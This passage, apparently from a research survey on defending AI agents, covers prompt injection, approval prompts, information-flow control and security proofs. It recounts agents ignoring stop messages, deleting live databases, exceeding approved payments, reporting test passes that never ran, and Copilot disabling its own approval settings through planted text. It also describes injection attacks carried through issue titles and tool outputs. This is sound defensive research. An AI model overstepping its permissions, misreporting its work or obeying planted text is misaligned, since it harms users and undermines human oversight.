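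Ordinary tool use also shifts the state a little at each step, and over a long run these shifts can hide an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted $u$ to ignore the most common harmless shifts. On one benchmark, this raised the share of attacks DART caught on the model Qwen3-8B from 33% to 78%.

DART was tested on six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the first benchmark, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable. DART flagged every such run, along with 12% of harmless ones, and attack success fell from 84% to 25%. The second benchmark is closer to prompt injection, with harmful instructions planted in a few steps of an otherwise ordinary task. DART flagged 60% to 85% of these runs, depending on the model, with no false alarms, and attack success fell from 97% to 52%. Both benchmarks counted an attack as successful if the agent's final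 response was not a refusal, which is only a rough measure of harm.

In the second benchmark, the text DART picked as the cause was planted 78% to 83% of the time on five of the six models, compared with 22% to 30% for guessing. An approval prompt could use DART's result to tell the user which document had influenced a call.

DART added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, because it reuses numbers that the agent's model computes anyway. A rival method that uses another model to simulate the agent's next steps added about 6.7 seconds in a rough version that Wang and colleagues built.

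Another test compared DART with AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against written rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. In this test, DART stopped the agent instead of reminding it. When the user had split up a harmful task, no single call broke a rule, so AgentSpec blocked nothing and the attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs. With DART, none succeeded. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the planted instructions are for an action that a rule can cover, AgentSpec stopped every attack on all six models, while DART let through up to half of them on one model.

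Written rules therefore work better against forbidden actions that someone has anticipated, while a running total works better against harm that builds up. Xu notes a similar result in control evaluations, which test safeguards on the assumption that the model may be working against its overseers. In these evaluations, tracking suspicious build-up across changes catches gradual misbehaviour better than judging each change separately.

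With two of the models, AgentSpec's rules blocked so much legitimate work that the agents completed only 40% and 10% of harmless Slack tasks. Rules written for one set of tools also caught almost nothing when applied to another.

DART's reminder sometimes made attacks more likely to succeed. In tests with InjecAgent, the older benchmark of attacks through tool results, data-theft attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 33% of the time without DART and 87% with it. DART had detected the attacks, but its reminder quotes the planted text, and the small model apparently read the quoted instruction as a new one and followed it. With the reminder, Qwen models with 14 and 30 billion parameters resisted every attack.

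DART's check is a sum of numbers, so planted text cannot defeat it by persuasion, but an attacker with a copy of an open-weight model might be able to find wording that barely changes the total. Like MindGuard, which traces calls back to tool descriptions, DART needs access to the model's internals.

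## Usage records and incidents from deployed agents

When Anthropic announced auto mode as Claude Code's default in August 2026, it also published figures on how people had been using permission prompts in their own work.

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a proposed plan | 39% of plans |
| Had written an allow rule for shell commands, as of June 2026 | 49.5% of active command-line users |
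| Had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Began with permission checks off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Most of these prompts may well have deserved approval, so the 97% is weaker evidence of inattention than the trial with 1,053 paid testers, who all saw a command they should have refused.

The last three rows show how often nobody is asked to approve an action. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have an allow rule for any shell command and another 43% have one for a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with an allow rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of all active users have a nearly unlimited rule. If such a user's agent reads a malicious page and writes a Python script because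 of it, the script can run without an approval prompt. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Anthropic interprets the gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for single actions as a sign that users examine plans more closely. This is probably partly true, since people who reject two in five plans are not approving them by reflex. But a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, they will reject the plan 39% of the time, even if they examine each step no more closely than a single action.

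Many objections also have nothing to do with safety. A user may want a different design or notice that the plan leaves out a feature. Rejecting a plan before work begins is a normal, easy way to revise it, whereas refusing a command interrupts a task already under way. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one. Anthropic does not report why users rejected plans, so the 39% does not measure how often they would notice a step added by planted text.

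### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It started with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

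In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent caused harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and the systems flag all 10. If they also flag 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

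Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. For *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode. One of them, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work where an agent can do serious damage, which will make manual approval look worse than it is.

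The comparison has two further weaknesses. Some harmful actions in "manually approved" sessions may have run under an allow rule, without anyone seeing a prompt. The model that graded the sessions could also have made different mistakes in the two modes, and Anthropic reports no check of the model's grades against human grades. The result is consistent with the controlled trial, but it does not isolate the effect of the approver. Individual incidents can at least show what information an approver had.

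### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini, had deleted her emails after she told it to wait for her approval (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue's real inbox was much larger and filled the agent's context. She believes the resulting summary of that context left out her instruction.

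The agent then began deleting old emails in bulk. Yue sent it four messages in about three minutes, first asking what it was doing and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept going, and she had to run to the computer. A command visible in her screenshot was meant to spare recent emails and those on a keep list, although Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

The only check was Yue's instruction in the chat, which the agent itself had to remember and apply. If the program had required Yue's approval before each deletion, she would almost certainly have refused, since she was already using her phone to try to stop the agent.

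The lost instruction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed some. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence that the agent had kept the instruction, because her question had just reminded the agent of it. But a faulty summary of old messages does not explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. Perhaps the software did not pass them to the model while the model was working.

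### A deletion that looked logical

Three days after Yue's posts, the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code delete the database behind an online course platform, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of everything it manages in a state file.

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When Claude Code ran Terraform, it found no record of any infrastructure and started to build everything again.
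2. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, realised that something was wrong and stopped the process. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
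4. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's `destroy` command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that "looked logical" and let it continue.

The command deleted the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon, the cloud provider, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

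The old state file steered the agent, although nobody had planted anything. The critical change came at step 3, before the agent proposed the command. Running `destroy` with the first state file would have removed the duplicates, but running it with the second removed the platform. Grigorev could see the command and the agent's reason for it, but neither showed which file Terraform would use.

However, Grigorev had caught a mistake at step 2 because he saw a list of effects. A similar list before the deletion would have included the live database. He now has the agent write a plan, which he reviews before running the commands by hand. He has also turned on deletion protection and stores backups where Terraform cannot delete them.

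A deletion can also happen too fast for anyone to interrupt. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment and used an access token with far broader permissions than the task needed. One call to the cloud provider removed the database and its backups. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. The provider's system accepted the token, but a valid token showed only that the caller had access, not that anyone wanted the deletion.

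### Planted text in the field

In early 2026, the coding agent company Cline used a bot built on Claude to sort problem reports that the public submitted on GitHub. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes how an unknown person reportedly used planted text and a weakness in Cline's build system to get credentials for publishing its software. The text was in a report's title, and the bot treated it as an instruction, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), from the grith.ai blog.

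The person obtained the credentials on 27 January, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). On 17 February, someone used a credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's program that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that anyone's data had leaked.

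An approver reviewing the bot's actions in January might have noticed that it was doing something unrelated to sorting reports. Such a review could not have helped in February, because the bot played no part in publishing the altered program. The service that distributed the program could verify that the credential was genuine, but not how the person had obtained it. Approving an agent's actions protects against later harm only if the approver recognises the action that makes that harm possible.

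Planted text can also come from a company the user trusts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a December 2026 case in which a developer's agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some queries returned a long block of text written for the agent instead of an answer. The text included requests for the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

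Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, which it called a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such prompts. The developer sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

Requiring approval for the original queries would not have kept this text out, because they were ordinary and went to the right company. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud. As The Hacker News points out, a certificate shows where a response came from but not whether its instructions are safe to follow. If the agent had obeyed, an approver could have caught the problem at the next step by asking why a cloud query needed the user's email address. But the text presented the address as a technical requirement, so a hurried approver might have accepted the request.

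### Actions that auto mode stopped

Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which auto mode's classifier blocked a harmful action before it ran.

In the first incident, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When an ordinary error stopped the upload, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. It could not read the error message, but it detected that the agent was about to make an internal report public.

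In the second case, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, during a long session. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of the processors training Anthropic's models. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a role with full control over the cloud account.

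Anthropic does not explain what changed the agent's plan in the second and third cases. The classifier could stop all three actions without that information, because the danger was visible in the proposed call or in the difference between the call and the request. Grigorev's case was harder because he had asked for a deletion and the agent proposed one. A classifier that sees earlier tool calls might have detected that the agent had unpacked the old folder, but it would also have had to infer that this changed what the command would delete.

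Anthropic chose these examples to show auto mode working, so they cannot show how often it works. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a block, which gives some idea of how often auto mode intervenes. Kunsman found that the blocks he saw made sense, but the 10% includes any mistaken blocks.

### What incident reports leave out

Some accounts that read like incidents are demonstrations. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a table of insurance claims after loading a file of instructions for handling work tickets. Eve Security, a security company, staged this as a controlled demonstration, and the article recommends the kind of product that would block it. The demonstration shows that an agent can follow harmful instructions in such a file, but it is not evidence that this has happened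 to a customer. In the Cline case, a researcher first demonstrated the weakness on a copy of Cline's code, and someone else then used it against the real project.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. These sites prove that someone has attempted the attack, but not that any agent has paid.

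Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating how often this happens would also require knowing how many sessions the agents ran and how many similar cases went unreported. The list also cannot show whether approval prompts help, because sessions in which someone refused a bad command rarely make the news.

Harm is also more likely to be reported when people notice it. When an agent deletes a live database, the service goes down and someone investigates. If the agent in the invoice task sends raw rows to the auditor, the user gets a message that the job is done and may never open the attachment. Cline's stolen credentials went unused for three weeks, and if the person who took them had never published anything, there might have been no incident to report.

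## Trials of checks placed before or outside the single action

Approval prompts often lack the information the approver needs, so researchers have tried putting the check elsewhere. An agent can commit to a plan before it reads any outside text. Software can label each piece of data by its source and block it from going where it isn't allowed, an approach called information-flow control. The software can also use these labels to ask for a person's approval only when untrusted text may have influenced an action.

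In the invoice task, an agent with a fixed plan would commit, before opening the vendor's note, to adding up the invoices, writing the totals to a file and emailing that file. The note could not then add a step that copies raw rows. With labels, the raw rows would be marked as off limits to the auditor and report.csv would inherit that label, so the software would block the email. If the labels only triggered an approval, the user would see a prompt because the agent had read the note, and the prompt could name the note as the reason. In practice, both methods work less neatly than this.

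### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, plans first and reads later. It divides the work between two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, describes:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes the plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
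3. When a step requires reading outside text, a quarantined model reads it. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in the programming language Python inspects the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

The vendor's note would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything, but the note could still change that model's output. If the program requests a summary of the invoices, the output could contain raw rows, which the program would write to report.csv. If the program requests one number per invoice and adds them up in ordinary code, the note can at most change a number.

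*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Those figures date from 2025, so the gap might be larger or smaller with current models. CaMeL's security guarantee does not depend on the model, because a call that its policies forbid cannot run, however persuasive the planted text is.

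CaMeL cannot turn some requests into a program in advance. If the auditor emails a list of questions and the user tells the agent to deal with them, the right steps depend on the text of the email, which the privileged model is not allowed to read even when the email is harmless.

Later work extends the design. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about a whole run, such as one requiring that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. It proposes checking the whole program against such rules before anything runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to each other and tests it with five models.

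### Labels that follow the data

In May 2025, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Fides in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model look at outside text, but the model can do less afterward. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who built on Fides in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how it works:

1. Every tool result carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.
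2. Anything made from several pieces of data gets a combined label.
3. Fides stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees a variable's name but not its content, and can pass it to a tool or to a quarantined model.
4. The planning model may open a variable if it has to. From then on, its whole context counts as untrusted.
5. Before a consequential call, the software compares the labels with a policy and blocks the call if it does not comply.

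The combined label of step 2 is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where $z$ is made from $x$ and $y$, and $\sqcup$ gives the strictest label that both inputs require. The result is untrusted if either input is. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a report built from both.

Two policies cover most cases. The trusted-action policy permits a call if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The permitted-flow policy permits a call that sends data out if every recipient is allowed to read that data. A call that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of these policies, while calls to other consequential tools must satisfy the trusted-action policy.

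Suppose the agent in the invoice task opens the vendor's note to find out why a figure does not match. This makes its context untrusted, so it can send report.csv only if the auditor is allowed to read everything that went into the file. The auditor is not allowed to read raw rows, so Fides blocks the email. Fides would also block a file containing only the totals, because they come from the same rows. To let the totals through, a developer would have to add a trusted step that sums the rows and relabels the result as readable by the auditor.

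If the agent never opens the note, the decision to send the file is trusted and the email goes out. This is usually right, since the note has not influenced the plan. But if a quarantined model read the note and put raw rows into its answer, the trusted-action policy alone would not stop those rows from going out.

Costa and colleagues report a modest drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues report a drop of up to 30% for systems of this type. In May, Microsoft (2026) added Fides as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a library for building agents, so developers can try it outside a benchmark.

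How well Fides protects an agent depends on how accurately its labels describe the data. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A poisoned tool description would therefore enter the context as trusted text, and stopping that attack would need another defence, such as description pinning. Like any monitor of a single run, Fides also cannot catch the calendar assistant's leak without raising false alarms.

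Missing records can also keep agents from completing harmless runs. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built blocks any action whose history it cannot establish. One of their agents completed 83% of harmless runs when the monitor had complete records and 77% when some events were missing.

### Measuring how often a person has to step in

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to systems like CaMeL and Fides. Researchers count a blocked action as a failure for the protected agent but let the unprotected agent do anything. A company that deployed the unprotected agent would have it ask a person to approve each consequential action. The real benefit of labels is making many of those requests unnecessary.

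Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without human approval while security holds. In their experiments, they track it with two numbers. One is the total number of approvals that a person would have to give across all completed tasks. The other is the task completion rate with at most $k$ approvals per task:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i : \text{task } i \text{ is completed and } v_i \le k\,\}\big|$$

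Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $v_i$ is the number of actions in task $i$ that break the policy and so need approval. Suppose an agent completes three of four tasks, and these need zero, one and four approvals. Its rate is 25% at $k=0$, 50% at $k=1$ and 75% with no limit.

They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of Fides. Its planning model has access to the labels and policies, and must justify opening a variable first. The table gives results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

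| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Same agent, but asks only when labels require it | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Labels alone removed a third of the approvals at the same overall completion rate. Hiding untrusted text in variables removed many more. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and Fides 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. Unlike the first column, the totals favour an agent that fails often, because they leave out approvals in tasks it did not complete.

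No one reviewed the calls in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues instead assumed that a person would approve every call that a completed task needed and refuse every call that came from planted text. Anthropic's trial with paid testers suggests that the second assumption is far too generous. It improves Prudentia's results less than those of the agent that always asks for approval, because Prudentia depends on a person less often.

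The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents on copies of the websites GitLab and Reddit. In each of its 84 cases, the agent has a simple task, either posting a comment or upvoting a post, and text from other users contains planted instructions. Across four models, these instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases, but they never diverted Prudentia. The ordinary agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, while Prudentia needed none. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model on both sites.

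WASP is close to an ideal case for Prudentia, though. An agent can post a comment without reading anything other users wrote, so Prudentia could leave every untrusted variable closed. Reconciling invoices, by contrast, requires the agent to use what suppliers wrote.

For tasks that depend on outside text, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list. Opening the email without endorsing it makes the context untrusted, so the user must approve ten actions. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete the list without those approvals.

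Endorsement would show the user the vendor's note before it could steer the agent, much as response approval does in VS Code. But if the user endorses the note without noticing the planted instruction, the software treats that instruction as trusted, and the email with the raw rows goes out without a prompt. A careless approval therefore does more damage here than it would under per-action approval.

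If users are asked to approve only actions that involve untrusted text, they won't be asked when an agent makes a mistake of its own with trusted text. Grigorev's agent deleted a live database after it unpacked his own old files, which the labels would probably have marked as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels can replace human approval for security but not for preventing errors of this kind.

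### Rules, a simulated reviewer and taint

Aljumaily and colleagues compared several defences on the same 13 tasks, some of which let an agent change the settings of industrial equipment. They tested each defence with 156 attacks on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
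|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Marking outside text, plus a model that looks for attacks | 10% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Strict rules on each call's arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to what the task needs | 1% | 8% |

Task-limited permissions worked even though, with them in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger one in 84%. The permissions did not reduce the number of harmless tasks completed. For the smaller model, completion rose from 50% to 71% because the rules also blocked its own mistakes.

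For the larger model, the detector did even better than the rules, and no attacks succeeded. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the detector might get past it. The attacks that got past the task-limited permissions all came from one task. In that task, planted text made the agent put a false statement in a report it was supposed to write, which no rule about tools or recipients can catch.

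For human approval and taint tracking, Aljumaily and colleagues had no experimental data and ran a simulation. Taint is the mark that a session carries once the agent has read untrusted text. In the simulation, the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability

$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\; 1 - 0.3L) \times 0.93^{k}$$

where $L$ is the average number of harmless requests per task and $k$ counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the requests already made in the same run. At $k=0$, a reviewer who gets one harmless request in every five tasks ($L=0.2$) catches about 85% of harmful actions. A reviewer who gets two per task ($L=2$) catches 36%. After ten earlier attempts, the first reviewer's rate falls to about 41%.

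This formula is assumed, not measured. Its direction agrees with the trials on people, but at $k=0$ it never falls below 27%, about twice what Anthropic's testers achieved. The last factor could be wrong in the other direction, because a series of strange requests might make a reviewer suspicious instead of careless.

In the simulation, where the attacker fully controlled the model and kept trying, a reviewer with taint labels but no rules let through a severe action in every run. A reviewer who never tired still did so in 93% of runs, so fatigue was not the main reason. Someone who misses one harmful request in ten has a 65% chance of missing at least one in ten tries. Automatically refusing all requests after the first one cut severe actions to 17% and reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by about four percentage points.

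The reviewer was more useful when it came after task-limited permissions. The permissions alone let at least one unauthorised action through in 23% of runs, though never a severe one. Asking the reviewer only about severe actions changed nothing, because the permissions had already blocked them. Asking it about minor actions in tainted sessions as well reduced the share of runs with an unauthorised action to 9%, with 0.57 review requests per harmless task.

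Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated the loss of taint labels. With task-limited permissions, losing every label raised harm only to the level seen with the rules alone. With weaker rules and a reviewer who used the labels to decide what to look at, severe actions rose from 1.5% to 7.7% of runs. These percentages follow from the assumed formula and should not guide real settings. It is sounder to conclude that if a reviewer sees only what the labels flag, a labelling error defeats both the labels and the review.

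### Approving a plan that the agent may not follow

A person can also approve a plan, as in Claude Code's plan mode, where users reject 39% of proposed plans. But approval protects the user only if the agent then follows the plan.

Agents often do not follow the plans they state. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents said they would do, what they did and what they reported afterward, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers, most of them with Claude Code. In the 2,646 sessions with a recognisable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps.

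These were mostly plans the agent mentioned as it worked, not plans a user had formally approved, which an agent might follow more closely. A language model extracted the steps, and 33 of the 171 checked by hand did not appear in the agent's text. Some of the "abandoned" steps may therefore never have been part of a plan.

Leaving the plan was not a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Agents learn as they read code, and a good agent changes its plan in response. Software that held an agent to its original steps would block a lot of useful work along with the steered actions.

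The reports are a more serious problem for a user who approves a plan and then reads only the summary. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured whether a report resembled the plan more than the work itself:

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

$R$, $P$ and $L$ are the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log, such as reading, writing or running a command. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run tests, but instead reads and then writes twice. If it reports the planned actions, the score is $(3-2)/3$, or about 0.33. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

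The median score was zero, so reports were not generally skewed toward the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report was skewed toward that plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the correlation. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test run.

Suppose the user in the invoice task approves a plan to send only totals, and the agent then reads the vendor's note and sends raw rows. The agent could easily report that it had sent the totals as planned. This is an extrapolation, because the study covers only coding agents and did not look at planted text. Still, it suggests that the plan should be compared with the log, not with the agent's summary. CaMeL avoids the problem by having an interpreter run the planned program, which the model cannot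 depart from.

### Tying an approval to what the person saw

Even after a correct approval, an agent can take an action that the approval does not cover. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, agents had to get approval before making a payment, and each approval covered one action and one amount. On nine tasks that the researchers checked closely, agents broke this rule in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they made a payment. The count ranged from none of 67 attempts with Grok to 17 of 64 with Gemini. In one case, Gemini had approval for only $43,650 but transferred $51,800 after seeing that its request for a higher amount was still pending.

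Software could have refused that transfer by comparing two numbers. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this check in *Guarded Commits*. When a person approves something, the system stores the decision in a permanent record along with the evidence that the person saw. A separate program, the adapter, holds the only credential for the irreversible action. It acts only if four conditions hold:

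- The path that the agent actually took went through the required approval step.
- The approval dates from the same version of the rules and of the record that the current run uses.
- The file or change about to go out is identical to the one that the person approved.
- If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule, that was permissible in this case and left its own entry in the record.

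The adapter would refuse to send report.csv if the agent rewrote it after the user had approved it. But if the file already contained raw rows when the user approved it, every condition would hold and the email would go out. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their design cannot show that the reviewer decided correctly. But a developer can specify what evidence the reviewer must see, which could include the user's restriction and the file's contents.

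The evidence for the design is thin so far. The program that checks for missing approval steps made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans, but this tests the code more than security. Common coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor also do not meet the main requirement, because they typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

An approval that carries over to later actions may not match what the person wants, even when the recorded context is exactly the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on public records of people reviewing code, machine translations and writing suggestions, by reusing an earlier decision whenever the same case came up again. For writing suggestions, this would have replaced 72% of the decisions, but the person had actually decided differently in about 38% of those. Writing is partly a matter of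 taste, though, and for code changes the rule applied to less than 1% of reviews.

Circumstances can also change after an approval, as they did in Agno's outdated bank transfers. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes single-use approvals, with a check afterward that the action made only the approved changes.

### What proofs say about agent designs

Trials can show that known attacks fail, but not that every attack will. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves which of 25 small agent designs leak data, checking every step with the proof assistant Isabelle. He compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys planted text. A design counts as secure if planted text reveals only what an attacker could also have learned from the reference agent. An assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests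 a meeting therefore passes, because an attacker could get the calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting.

A second paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), applies the same idea to hijacking, in which planted text makes the agent do something the reference agent never would. The table lists verdicts on several common defences.

| Defence | Prevents added leaks | Prevents hijacking |
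|---|---|---|
| Removing risky tools when the agent first reads untrusted text | Yes | Yes |
| Removing them later | No | No |
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it | No | No |
| Approval of the next use of a tool | No | No |
| Approval of the exact call | Yes, except through timing | Yes |
| List of permitted arguments | Yes | No |
| Quarantined model without tags | No | Yes |
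| Quarantined model with tags like CaMeL's | Yes, if refused requests stay hidden | Yes |

The two rows on approval show why it matters what a person approves. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the software treats this as permission to send one email. Planted text can make the agent send her private data first, which uses up the permission and blocks her reply. If the approval covers the exact text, the agent can send only that text. An attacker who can see exactly when the message is sent might still learn a little, because the agent may send it slightly earlier when the private data matches the approved reply.

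The proof treats Alice's approval as correct, and an exact approval in the invoice task would still not cover what report.csv contains.

Safeguards also have to be ones the agent can't change. Dongol analyses a weakness in GitHub Copilot, reported in 2025, in which text planted in a source file led the agent to edit its own settings. That edit needed no approval and switched off approval for everything else. VS Code now asks the user before the agent changes those settings.

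Even a secure design can let a harmful value through. Dongol considers an agent that must pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice tells the agent to pay a second person as well, obeying counts as a hijack, because the plan contains only one payment. Obeying an instruction to change the payee to Mallory leaves the plan intact but sends the money to the wrong person. This does not count as a hijack, because an invoice that simply named Mallory as the payee would have had the same effect.

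A quarantined model can also return a harmful value. In one online game, a language model checks players' access codes. Dongol replayed its recorded answers and found one short input that it had accepted for 43 accounts with 36 different codes. He picked these accounts because the input worked on them, so they do not show how common the weakness is. Comparing the codes in ordinary software fixed the problem. For the same reason, ordinary software should add up the invoices.

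The strongest defence in the table, removing the payment tool when the agent opens an invoice, is also the most disruptive. It stops every planted payment, but also stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of known payees allows the legitimate payment and blocks payments to anyone else, but it doesn't block a second payment to someone on the list.

The proofs also cover only agents that set their plan before reading untrusted text. Codex and Claude Code normally choose each call as they go, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.
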